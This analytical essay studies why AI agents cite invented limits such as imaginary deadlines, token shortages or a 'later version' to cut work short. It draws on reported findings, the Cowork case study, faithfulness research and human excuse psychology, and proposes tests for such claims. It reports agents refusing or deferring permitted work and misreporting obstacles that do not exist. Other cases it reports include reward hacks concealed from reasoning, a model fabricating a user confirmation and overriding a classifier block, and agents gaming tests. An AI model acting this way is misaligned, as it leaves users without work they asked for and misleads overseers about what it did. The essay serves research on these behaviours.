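Sonnet 4.5 was partly responding to a real limit, its context window, which held 200,000 tokens according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Cognition's finding that the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it approached that limit. It also cut corners or left tasks unfinished when plenty of room remained. Its estimates of the tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

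An agent that stops because it expects to run out of tokens must believe that

*N* > *R*

where *N* is the number of tokens it expects to need and *R* is the number it thinks it has left. When models abandon puzzles that would fit, Igbinedion and colleagues blame an *N* that is too high. Cognition's finding concerns an *R* that is too low, which can stop an agent even if it underestimates the work, as Bai and colleagues found Sonnet 4.5 tends to do. Suppose an agent has 80,000 tokens left and the next bug fix needs 30,000. If it expects the fix to take only 20,000 but thinks it has 15,000 left, it will still stop.

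Cognition stopped the shortcuts by switching on an experimental mode with a million-token window while capping Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. Devin could use no more tokens than before, so the model must have been responding to the limit it perceived. This is close to a direct test of the misjudgment theory.

But Nolan gives no run counts, and a habit learned in training could produce the same result. If Sonnet 4.5 had learned to wrap up once its window was 70% full, it would never have reached that point in the new mode, because 200,000 tokens is 20% of a million.

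As with Opus 4.6, larger context windows may explain some of the improvement in newer agents. Anthropic lists a million-token window for several models, including Claude Fable 5.2. A session of 150,000 tokens would fill three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's standard window but 15% of Fable 5.2's. *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story from July 2026, says Cognition trusts Fable 5 to work through the night, but this is weak evidence because it comes from the vendor.

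### Context resets

In an article about building a harness that could write whole applications unattended, Anthropic reports the same problem. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early so often that compaction alone was not enough, since compaction does not give the agent a clean slate.

The company therefore used context resets. The harness cleared the window completely and started a new agent, which read a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps. This solved the problem, but it used extra tokens and made the harness slower and more complicated. The new agent also relied on the handoff file to contain everything it needed.

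With compaction, a full context window no longer ended the work, but Sonnet 4.5 still behaved as if it would, perhaps because its instructions did not mention compaction.

Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Window size cannot explain the improvement, because Opus 4.5 had the same 200,000-token context window as Sonnet 4.5. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the rule that the agent build one feature at a time.

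This seems to conflict with Redwood Research's finding that Opus 4.5 stopped early and cited time constraints that did not exist. The harnesses may account for the difference. In Anthropic's harness, a second agent tested each feature in a browser against criteria agreed in advance, and sent the work back if any score was too low. One stage of a game-making program had 27 such criteria. At first the reviewing agent talked itself into approving faulty work, and Anthropic needed several rounds of adjustment to make it strict. Greenblatt's reviewers at Redwood often accepted excuses. Opus 4.5 may still have tended to stop early in Anthropic's harness, which then corrected for it.

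### Agents that manage their own context

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their harness let the model decide when to compact its own history, and a live indicator showed how full its context was. The tasks were 90 research questions about US federal finances and 22 machine-learning competitions. The researchers varied the context budget from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

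The standard instructions told the models to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Without that sentence, three of the four models compacted much earlier.

| Model | Context budget | Median use at first compaction, with the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% |

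Opus typically began compacting after about 20,000 tokens, when it still had more than 100,000 left. The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was less sensitive to the instruction.

Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety and suggest that it comes from training. Kimi K3's developers penalized overly long runs, which may have taught the model to save tokens even when it has room. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, and they do not know how all four models were trained. But a length penalty fits these results better than the models misjudging their remaining tokens, because the indicator showed them how many they had left.

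Early compaction is not an invented constraint, because the agent keeps working and makes no false claim. It may even be sensible, and Opus lost no noticeable accuracy by compacting early. But at budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower when they compacted early than with automatic compaction.

The models also differed when a limit really was close. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, the harness warned them that their context was nearly full. Opus mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its answer, while the other three models mostly compacted their context and continued. Opus could have done the same. At small budgets it scored lower than it did with automatic compaction, possibly because it answered too soon.

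### Estimates of time

An agent that says it is short of time might be wrong about how long the work will take or how long it has already been working. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* tested both.

The researchers assembled AgentTime, a set of 235 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, and removed the tasks' built-in time limits. They asked agents running in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, how long each task would take, then timed the work from outside. The threefold overestimate for Fable 5 and the sevenfold one for GPT-5.6 Sol come from this comparison. In runs that scored at least 95%, Fable still overestimated 3.1-fold and Sol 9.9-fold, so the errors are not explained by agents failing quickly.

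In another experiment, agents had to rebuild programs from compiled versions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tended to guess about an hour and a half whatever the program. The researchers measured how closely the forecasts followed the real durations with an exponent *k*:

predicted time ∝ (actual time)^*k*

A value of 1 means forecasts rise in proportion to the real duration, and 0 means they never change. Opus scored 0.24 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.19. At 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long. Opus's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to the actual mean of 85, mainly because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual forecast.

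Agents were much better at saying how long they had already worked, provided they could see a clock. The researchers copied finished sessions and asked each copy how long the task had taken. Copies with a clock tool were right almost every time, and copies with only their ordinary tools were off by a few percentage points. Estimates were clearly worse when a model worked outside the harness from only a reconstructed transcript, and removing the timestamps from that transcript doubled the error.

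So an agent that can check a clock doesn't need to guess how long it has worked. But neither kind of mistake explains an imaginary deadline. An agent that thinks a job will take three hours has no reason to cut it short unless it also believes it has less than three hours.

The forecasts may not affect when agents stop. On the program-rebuilding tasks, Sol stopped after about thirty minutes in Codex, almost regardless of difficulty. GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, although their forecasts were similar in both. If high forecasts made agents stop, changing the harness should have had less effect on the number of turns.

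Agents can also pick up claims about time from one another. In AI Village, a project where several agents work together, one agent said it had worked for "80+ minutes" when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

A commenter on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* pointed out that earlier papers had similar results. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models overestimated their runtime four- to sevenfold, mostly on tasks lasting no more than a few minutes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) found that timestamps improved models' judgments about when elapsed time matters, but not dramatically. This is compatible with the near-perfect answers in the clock experiment, because reading a clock is easier than deciding what to do about the time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models change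 their behavior when a prompt expresses urgency, so an agent might hurry because of the wording alone.

### Too much time, too few tokens

The AgentTime researchers say *BAGEN*, by Lin and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion about budgets, since it found that agents usually underestimate what they still need. But *BAGEN* mostly measured tokens. Its one task with a time budget counted simulated weeks of running a warehouse, not the agent's own runtime.

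Both results can be right. Leaving aside time spent waiting for tools,

time = tokens ÷ writing speed

so an agent that underestimates its writing speed can expect too few tokens and still expect to take too long. Suppose a task needs 30,000 tokens and the model writes 75 a second, which takes just under 7 minutes. If the agent expects to need 20,000 tokens but thinks it writes 10 a second, it will predict about 33 minutes. It has underestimated the tokens by a third and overestimated the time fivefold. The AgentTime researchers report that agents do tend to underestimate how fast they write.

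### Real limits that agents do not mention

Agents can also fail to mention a real limit. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* (2026), a blog post, describes a small test with 250 requests to Sonnet 4.5. The test used five tasks, such as fixing three bugs or writing functions from a description, and seven conditions. A program searched each answer for the required content and for words such as "sorry" or "running low". The blogger called a wrong or incomplete answer without such words "silent degradation".

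No answers degraded silently when there was room for 8,000 tokens, but 44% did under a 250-token cap. The rate was about 20% when the task came after a long conversation.

These figures are not good evidence that the model concealed anything. It could not see the caps, and the 250-token cap cut off 82% of answers, so the model had no opportunity to explain. In the long conversations, no limit was close, and every failure came from a single task. One of the failures was writing test cases as ordinary text instead of runnable code. The blogger made only five or ten requests for each combination of task and condition, and the scoring program may have passed some answers that the cap had cut short.

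In one condition, the blogger told the model that it had about 500 tokens left but did not enforce the limit. Every answer was correct, though on the task that asked for a plan, the model wrote a shorter plan relative to its code. A stated budget therefore does not always make a model give up, at least on short tasks. Greenblatt's agents, which used budgets as an excuse to stop working, were doing much longer tasks.

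*BAGEN* provides better evidence that agents overlook real limits, because the models could see how much of the budget they had used. Lin and colleagues found that in runs that eventually failed, the models' belief that they would succeed fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures*, models kept to deadlines given in turns but ignored the same deadlines given in minutes.

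### How to check a claim

A user can check an agent's claim about a limit by asking the agent where the limit came from, comparing the answer with the log, and rerunning the work with the limit extended or removed. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that an agent with a 200,000-token window fixes four of fifteen bugs and reports that its context is nearly full.

1. **Ask for the source.** The user makes a copy of the session, so that the question does not affect the original, and asks the agent to quote the text that mentions the limit. The answer is only a lead, because the agent may invent that too. Here it says that a usage indicator showed 90%.

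2. **Compare the answer with the log.** The agent's own context may be incomplete, since compaction can remove messages from it. The harness's log is more reliable if it keeps everything. Anthropic's hosted agent service stores such a log outside the context window and can return the events just before a given moment. In this case the log contains no usage indicator. The last response used 2,000 tokens of uncached input, 9,000 of input newly saved to a cache, 106,000 of input read from the cache and 3,000 of output. All four count toward the window, as Anthropic's documentation explains, so the total is 120,000 tokens, or 60%. The claim is false and its supposed source does not exist.

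3. **Extend the limit.** The user goes back to just before the agent gave up and makes 40 copies of the session. Half run with a 200,000-token window and half with a million-token window, and the instructions state the size in otherwise identical words. As in Cognition's setup, the harness lets both groups use only 200,000 tokens. The user avoids adding encouragement such as "take your time", which could change the result by itself.

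4. **Rerun and count.** Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a single rerun shows little. Suppose 14 of the 20 copies with the smaller window stop before attempting a fifth bug.

| Result with the larger window | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 stop early | The agent was responding to the limit it perceived, because of a misjudgment or a habit tied to how full the window is |
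| 14 of 20 stop early and still blame the context | The claim does not depend on the size of the window |
| 14 of 20 stop early but now blame time | Something else makes the agent stop, and it changes its reason to suit the situation |
| 2 of 20 stop early, but the others fix no more bugs | The perceived limit affected when the agent stopped, but it could not readily fix the remaining bugs anyway |

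With 20 copies in each group, the difference between 14 and 2 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference between 14 and 10 could easily be.

Evaluations should count attempts as well as successful fixes. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that simply letting agents make more tool calls did not improve their performance. An agent given a larger allowance could therefore work longer and still fix nothing more.

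Other claims need small changes to the procedure. If the agent cites a deadline and the log contains none, there is nothing to extend, so the user can state in half of the copies that there is no deadline. If the agent says it lacks a permission, the user can grant that permission and see whether it does the work. If it reports a system fault, the log may be enough to check the claim, provided it records every tool call and error.

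## Whether the stated reason drives the shortcut

A stated reason drives a shortcut if the agent would have kept working without it. This is separate from whether the reason is true or sincere. An agent that wrongly believes it is running out of tokens may stop because of that belief, while another may cite a real deadline when it was going to stop anyway. If a mistaken belief drives the shortcut, correcting it should get the agent to finish the remaining work. If it doesn't, the agent will probably find another excuse.

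Three signs suggest that the reason makes no difference:

- The agent drops a reason when the user refutes it, then takes the same shortcut for a new one.
- The agent quotes an instruction that forbids the shortcut and takes it anyway.
- The agent takes the same shortcut at other times without giving any reason.

None of these signs is conclusive. An agent could have several reasons, each enough to make it stop. It could also weigh an instruction against something else, or act on a reason it never writes down. But the signs are easy to look for in a log, and the banking agent showed a version of the first when it kept making excuses after receiving the correct balance.

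### A project without a deadline

The developer in the O'Reilly article was preparing releases of the Quality Playbook, an open-source bug-finding tool. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, planned the work, sent instructions to a separate worker agent and reviewed the results. The developer alone set the schedule and had told Cowork that every outstanding fix belonged in the current version.

Cowork kept proposing to leave some of them for later. The developer eventually had it search about six weeks of chat history for such proposals, and it found more than a dozen. Five of these directly contradicted the rule while the rule was still in the conversation.

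Forgetting the rule does not explain this. Cowork labeled some work as acceptable to defer and, in the same message, accurately quoted the rule against deferring it. The worker agent, which had a separate context, once listed deferral as one of three options and noted that the rule allowed only the other two.

Cowork kept deferring work even as its reasons changed. It first cited a next version that nobody had planned, and later "carry-forward", which it admitted was an invention when the developer asked what it meant. Within a day of that admission, it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. The next morning it proposed a release with seven known bugs documented for later and cited the rule against deferral in support, as though the only alternative were to defer them silently. Another time, it asked whether the developer wanted two problems fixed now, but filed both as "deferred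 to v1.5.8" in the same response.

This is good evidence that no single reason was responsible, since the behavior outlasted each of them. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, partly because Cowork counted the incidents itself and many were only proposals the developer could refuse. Software teams routinely postpone minor fixes, so Cowork may have been imitating normal practice rather than looking for a way to stop.

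### Why a banned phrase came back in other words

Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read a draft of the article, suggested that the agent cannot leave an item open. She described the invented release as "a place to put open items so they stop counting as open."

If she is right, the stated reason lets the agent treat an unfixed bug as settled, even though something else pushes it to stop. An agent like this might fix the bug if it had no acceptable label left for postponing it, but banning one label won't achieve that. Cowork stopped using the term "carry-forward" and kept deferring work under other descriptions.

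The developer also banned closing offers that began "want me to", but replaced the ban within a day. Cowork had predicted in its own analysis that it would switch to wording such as "your call".

The replacement rule requires the agent to stop once it finishes a piece of work, without proposing next steps for the user, declaring future work on its own authority, or leaving a task waiting for the user's approval. An invented v1.5.8 breaks this rule whatever the agent calls it. The rule also counts stopping as a success, so the agent doesn't need to attach a plan for later. The developer compares this with *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, a 2026 paper that tested agents on 200 coding tasks where the right choice was to change nothing. The agents made unwanted changes 35% to 65% of the time, and doing nothing had to count explicitly as success before they would choose it.

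The old pattern did not return during hundreds of turns of planning, code review and writing, but the developer noticed the same pressure on different work, in a form the rule did not cover. Soto had written a similar rule for herself, and neither of them could tell how much of the improvement came from the rule and how much from spotting the pattern early and steering around it. This is the experience of two people over short periods, with no comparison group.

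### What the agent said about its motives

Before settling on that rule, the developer asked Cowork to review what had gone wrong. It listed five causes, the last of which was that it had supplied scripts to run immediately when it should have told the developer to check something first. "The pressure was self-imposed," it wrote, and there had been no urgent deadline.

Cowork wrote this after the fact, when asked for causes, and it concerns skipped checks rather than deferred bugs. Although it reads like an admission that the agent had invented a time limit and acted on it, it is no better as evidence than the earlier confession about "carry-forward", which did not change the agent's behavior either.

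The developer then tried a more careful prompt, asking the agent to label each claim as either visible in the transcript or a guess about its motives. The developer also suggested that the agent pays most attention to the beginning and end of a long conversation, and invited it to disagree. The agent found no evidence for this theory. It said that its responses depended on the developer's last message, so that it acted after a yes and gave a diagnosis after a no. The disagreement is mildly reassuring, since an agent trying only to please would have accepted the theory.

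Finally, the developer gave the whole transcript to an AI in a new chat, which had no earlier statements to defend. It concluded that the rush to release was part of a broader habit of ending every turn with another action ready to take. It had also read the self-analysis from the first chat, so its opinion was not independent.

The labels are the most useful part of the method. Anyone can check whether Cowork quoted the rule before breaking it, but a claim that it felt pressure is still a guess, even if many chats are consistent with it. Anthropic (2026) reports similar caution in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. The company describes the model as unusually skeptical of its self-reports, and the model repeatedly asked the company to verify them against evidence of its internal states.

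### How well written reasoning reflects causes

Written reasoning might be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model produces it before acting. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reason often isn't what drives its answer. According to the O'Reilly article, they biased a model's answer, asked it to explain itself, and got a plausible argument that never mentioned the bias. One way to create such a bias is to give the model sample questions whose correct answer is always (A). If the model then picks (A) for a new question and defends that choice with facts about the subject, those facts are not why it chose (A).

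The models in that study are now old, but training can produce the same gap in later ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to exploit flaws in their grading. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when a model's output drifts too far from what it would have written before training. Those models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, probably because the original model rarely wrote about cheating and doing so would have increased the penalty.

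Something similar happens when an agent invents a constraint for its user. The agent gives a respectable explanation for its behavior, but the behavior has another cause. Penalizing the true explanation was enough to produce the false one, so nobody had to reward the false one directly.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has measured a related effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model was not Gemini 4 Argon. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

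During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% measures vocabulary, not the share of hacks that disappeared from view. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their telltale features, the figures for every 1,000 initial hacks are as follows.

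| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

By this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, though apparently in fewer or milder words.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible (presumably to the grader), the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them. The comparison also shows that the model could carry out a hack without writing about it.

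Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution probably applies to excuses. A developer who penalized phrases such as "given time constraints" might get agents that stop just as early without mentioning time, which would leave users with less to check.

### Reasons the model does not write down

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that people who tried Mythos 5 before its release complained of laziness and "context anxiety", including cases where it stopped complex tasks early for unclear reasons. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found instances where it internally attributed stopping early to fatigue or a limited token budget but, rather than giving either as an excuse, mentioned neither.

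An agent may therefore have a reason for a shortcut even when it states none, so the lack of a stated reason is weaker evidence than it first appears. The finding also gives some support to the view that agents misjudge their limits, because the idea of a shortage was present in the model and not just in its report.

But an internal reason can be an excuse too. A language model has no body, and nothing in the card suggests that anything like tiredness limited its work. The model may associate "fatigue" with stopping late in a long task, as a human writer would. The card's summary of the finding mentions no test of whether this association caused the model to stop, and gives no count of the cases.

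In other cases, the order of events helps show whether the stated reason drove the action. In less than 0.01% of the internal responses that Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5 read more permission into its instructions than they contained. In one case, a user asked it to publish an HTML document, and a classifier blocked it from overwriting a separate file. The model then reasoned that its instructions had also covered the overwriting, though "less explicitly". Because this argument came after the blocked attempt, it can't have prompted that attempt, though it could have prompted another. In a different case, the model fabricated a message in which the user confirmed a change to an experiment, and then made the change. These are invented permissions rather than invented constraints, but they raise the same doubt about whether the justification led to the action.

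### Desperation and the token budget

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector, a direction in the model's activity that represents the concept of that emotion. The researchers stress that these vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

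In a coding session at Anthropic, the model had used a lot of its token budget. The "desperate" vector became active and the "happy" vector became less active as the model wrote, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." This snippet from a single session shows only that the vector changes and the remark about tokens occurred together.

The stronger evidence comes from seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector while it worked, and counted how often it cheated to pass the tests.

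| Vector | Cheating when suppressed | Cheating when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | About 5% | About 70% |
| Calm | About 65% | About 10% |

The largest steering changes were a tenth of the typical strength of the model's activity. On one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than the standard function allows. It cheated 30% of the time without steering, every time when desperation was added at half the maximum strength, and never when the same amount was subtracted.

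When the researchers amplified desperation on this task by adding a vector, the example they published showed no sign of it. The model calmly noted that most of the test lists followed a regular pattern and wrote a formula that worked only for such lists. The pattern did in a sense lead the model to the formula, as a reader would conclude, but the added vector had made the model far more likely to look for such a shortcut. Written reasoning can describe the steps accurately and still omit the deciding influence.

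The experiment tested whether desperation makes Claude cut corners, on tasks where the pressure came from failing tests. It did not test whether a shortage of tokens makes Claude desperate, though the results are sometimes taken to show both. The researchers do not report steering the model in the session with the token budget.

The direction of the effect also fits poorly with the idea that desperation causes excuses. In the unsteered example where the model did not cheat, it correctly explained that Python was too slow to meet the time limit. With desperation amplified, the model faked a success instead of reporting that obstacle. If the same thing happens in long sessions, desperation might lead to fewer excuses and more faked work.

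### Reasons that do guide action

Some stated reasons clearly affect what a model does. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study in which Emmons and colleagues found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model that can't solve a problem in one step has to write out its reasoning, where a reader can follow it.

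In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a second model read o3-mini's written reasoning on coding tasks to catch reward hacking, a form of cheating. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone, even when the second model was weaker than o3-mini. The reasoning must therefore have some connection with the behavior.

Information about a limit can also change how a model works. In *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, Sonnet 4.5's plans shrank by about 35% relative to the code under a stated budget, while hidden caps left the proportion unchanged. So the model was responding to what it had read about the limit, at least on that one task. Devin's shortcuts likewise stopped when the model had a larger window but no more tokens to use.

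However, deciding to stop is much easier than solving a hard problem. An agent can do it without writing out any steps, so Emmons and colleagues' result may not extend to excuses. The kind of reason probably matters. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, a model could calculate how many tokens the full solution needed and compare that with its allowance. If it wrote out the calculation and got it wrong, the mistake could well be why it stopped. The phrase "given time constraints" involves no calculation, and an agent can add it to any decision. Stock phrases should therefore be less likely than worked estimates to drive a shortcut, which researchers could test.

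### An experiment to separate the two

Extending a limit, as in the context window test described earlier, changes the agent's situation. Researchers could test whether the reason itself matters by keeping the situation the same and changing only the sentence that states the reason.

Researchers would collect sessions in which an agent wrote an invented constraint in its reasoning and then stopped. They would rewind each session to just after that sentence and make copies with different wording. The agent would then continue from each copy.

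| What the copy contains | If the reason drives the stop | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The original claim about time | Usually stops | Usually stops |
| The same claim in other words | Usually stops | Usually stops |
| A neutral remark of similar length | Usually continues | Usually stops |
| A statement that there is no deadline | Usually continues | Usually stops, perhaps with a new reason |

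The reworded claim is there to check that the editing itself doesn't disturb the agent. The effect of the reason is

*E* = (share that stop with the original claim) − (share that stop with the neutral remark)

In a hypothetical example, 70% of agents stop with the original claim and 60% stop with the neutral remark. *E* is then 10 percentage points, so the reason matters a little, but most of the agents would have stopped without it. With 100 independent copies of each version, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 23 points, which includes zero. With 400 copies of each, it would narrow to about 3 to 17 points.

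The agent may repeat the claim a few lines later, which would make the reason look less important than it is. The researchers would therefore also need a version in which a second model watches the reasoning and replaces each new excuse as it appears. This version would also test Soto's idea. If agents stop after losing one excuse but carry on after losing all of them, the excuse works as a permission. If they stop in silence, the excuse was not needed.

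Researchers cannot test a reason by editing text if the model never writes it down, as with the token shortage in Mythos 5. Instead, they would have to identify the internal signal for a shortage and suppress it while the agent works, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with desperation. They would also need to suppress an unrelated signal by the same amount in other copies of the agent, because any disturbance of that size might change when the agent stops.

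## How the claims compare with human excuses

*Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) divides people's explanations for improper or unexpected behavior into excuses and justifications. Someone who makes an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. A soldier who has killed makes an excuse if he says he was following orders, and offers a justification if he says the enemy deserved it.

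Excuses come in four common forms. The speaker can blame an accident, plead ignorance or a lack of free choice (Scott and Lyman call this defeasibility), appeal to biological drives, or blame someone else's behavior. Most invented constraints resemble one of the first two.

| What the agent claims | Closest human category | What the claim implies |
|---|---|---|
| It ran out of time, tokens or money | Excuse: no free choice | It would have continued if it could |
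| It lacked permission | Excuse: no free choice | A rule stopped it |
| A system failed | Excuse: accident | The fault lay elsewhere |
| The task is infeasible | Excuse, though a loose fit | Nobody could have done it |
| The work belongs in a later version | Justification | Leaving it was the right decision |

The wording can move a claim from one category to the other. An agent that says its budget ran out is making an excuse, but one that says it stopped to save the user money is justifying a choice. Redwood Research describes examples of both. Agents made excuses for failing tests by dismissing them as mere timeouts when the delay was a sign that the code was hanging. When a reviewer pointed out that an experiment did not follow the instructions, agents were reluctant to delete it and sometimes justified keeping it by relabeling it as a control.

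An excuse depends on a fact, such as whether a deadline existed, which the user can often check in a log. A justification also depends on what the user wanted, so the user may have to give a clearer instruction.

*To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations improved people's sense of fairness and their reactions more when they were excuses than when they were justifications. If AI reviewers have picked up the same preference from human text, they should accept "time constraints" as a reason for unfinished work more readily than "out of scope". This would be simple to test by giving reviewers identical unfinished work with one explanation or the other.

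### What people gain from excuses

In a 1988 review, the psychologists C. R. Snyder and Raymond Higgins described excuse-making as shifting the blame for a bad outcome away from whatever is central to a person's sense of self. A student who fails an exam would rather blame a bad night's sleep than a lack of intelligence. Snyder and Higgins argued that making excuses protects both self-image and the feeling of being in control.

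Excuses may also make the bad behavior possible. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that most juvenile delinquents accept society's rules, since many feel guilty when they break them, and so need a way to set the rules aside. One way is to deny responsibility by blaming unloving parents, bad companions or a slum neighborhood. The delinquent then sees himself as something like a "billiard ball" pushed around by outside forces. Sykes and Matza suggested that people often find such excuses before the act, which removes the guilt in advance.

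Soto's idea about the invented software release is similar, because she thinks the label allows the agent to leave a bug unfixed. But Sykes and Matza proposed a theory without testing whether the excuse came before the act, and what a delinquent says after being caught is weak evidence of what he thought beforehand. With agents, researchers can test this by rewinding a session and removing the excuse.

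### Creating an obstacle in advance

People sometimes go further and create a real obstacle before a test, so they can blame it if they fail. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. Steven Berglas and Edward Jones demonstrated it in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success* (1978).

The researchers gave college students either soluble or insoluble problems and, in the first experiment, told all of them that they had done well. Students with insoluble problems had no idea how they had succeeded and little reason to expect to do it again. Before a retest on similar problems, each student chose between a drug that supposedly improved performance and one that supposedly impaired it. Men who had worked on insoluble problems preferred the impairing drug, but the other men and the women did not. A second experiment found the same preference among men,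 but only if they had been told they had succeeded.

A made-up example shows why a handicap can protect a reputation. Suppose half of all students are able and the chances of failing are as follows.

| | Able student fails | Less able student fails |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10% | 80% |
| Impairing drug | 60% | 95% |

An observer who sees a student fail without the drug should put the chance that the student is able at

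0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 11%

With the drug, the figure is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

The drug made students more likely to fail, but it made failure weaker evidence of low ability. It even made students who passed look more able, since the chance that a successful student was able rose from 82% to 89%.

This calculation assumes that the observer treats the handicap as bad luck. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, by Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg, tested what happens when observers know the handicap was chosen. Its 400 participants judged contestants in an imaginary quiz show. A contestant needed eight correct answers to pass and could be evaluated on all 20 answers or on a random 10, which made passing harder. Participants first judged contestants without knowing that the harder option could be chosen. They rated those who failed on 10 answers at about 35 out of 100, and those who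 failed on 20 at 17 or 18.

Participants then played contestants themselves and afterwards revised their ratings. The rating for failing on 10 answers dropped by only 3 points in one experiment and 7 in the other, so even people who had just used the trick still gave it considerable credit.

In the version where the goal was to appear competent, participants chose the handicap mainly for very weak or very strong contestants, because it was unlikely to change their results. Greenblatt's agents fit the pattern for weak contestants, since they tended to skip the parts they were likely to get wrong. There is no comparable evidence that they make excuses on work they find very easy.

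Self-handicapping in the strict sense means creating an obstacle, whereas an agent that cites an imaginary deadline only claims one. A closer parallel is an agent that avoids finding out whether its work is any good. Redwood Research found that agents were very reluctant to test a whole program end to end and tended to write narrow tests that were sure to pass. Greenblatt guesses that failed tests led to lower rewards in training, which would explain the habit without assuming that the agents care about their reputation.

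People handicap themselves less when they have a better option. Tucker, Vuchinich and Sobell (1981), in *Alcohol Consumption as a Self-Handicapping Strategy*, gave 96 men access to both alcohol and study materials before an expected retest. The men generally did not use alcohol as a handicap, but the 32 participants in a second experiment, who had no study materials, did. The status line that let Gemini report a failed retrieval had a loosely similar effect, although it gave Gemini an honest way to report failure, while the study materials gave the men a way to avoid failing.

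### How often students invent excuses

Most data on invented excuses come from surveys of students. In 1992, Caron, Whitbourne and Halgin reported that 68% of their sample had made at least one fraudulent excuse in college. Roig and Caso found 72% in 2005. *The Cultural Phenomenon of the Lying College Student*, a blog post, attributes the 72% to a survey that 565 students took and 211 completed in full. It misdates the study and conflates it with the 1992 one, so the sample size is uncertain.

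Illness, a family emergency and not having understood the assignment were the three most common excuses, both false and true. Students apparently choose lies that resemble ordinary misfortunes. In *An Investigation of Factors That Influence Fraudulent Academic Excuse Making*, Curry (2023) found that students considered a family emergency the most believable excuse.

About 80% of the students who made false excuses wanted more time to study or finish an assignment. Agents that invent a deadline, by contrast, claim to have no time and then stop working.

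These percentages can't be set beside the counts of agent phrases. A survey counts people who did something at least once over several years, whereas the AMD script counted individual messages. If a student has *n* assignments and invents an excuse for each with probability *r*, the chance of at least one false excuse is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

A student who lies about 1.3% of assignments has a 72% chance of lying at least once over 100 assignments. Over 40 assignments, the same chance requires a rate of 3.1%. The surveys don't report the number of assignments, and students differ in how often they lie, so the rate per assignment is unknown.

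The two methods also count different things. Students report lies they remember and are willing to admit. A student who mistakenly believed there was no time left would not report a fraudulent excuse, but an agent in the same position might still have invented a constraint.

Roig and Caso also found that making false excuses correlated with cheating (0.38) and plagiarism (0.27), so the habits overlap but are far from identical. Researchers could test Greenblatt's view that excuses and cheating by models are both forms of apparent-success-seeking by measuring whether models that make more excuses also cheat more.

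### People who believe their own reasons

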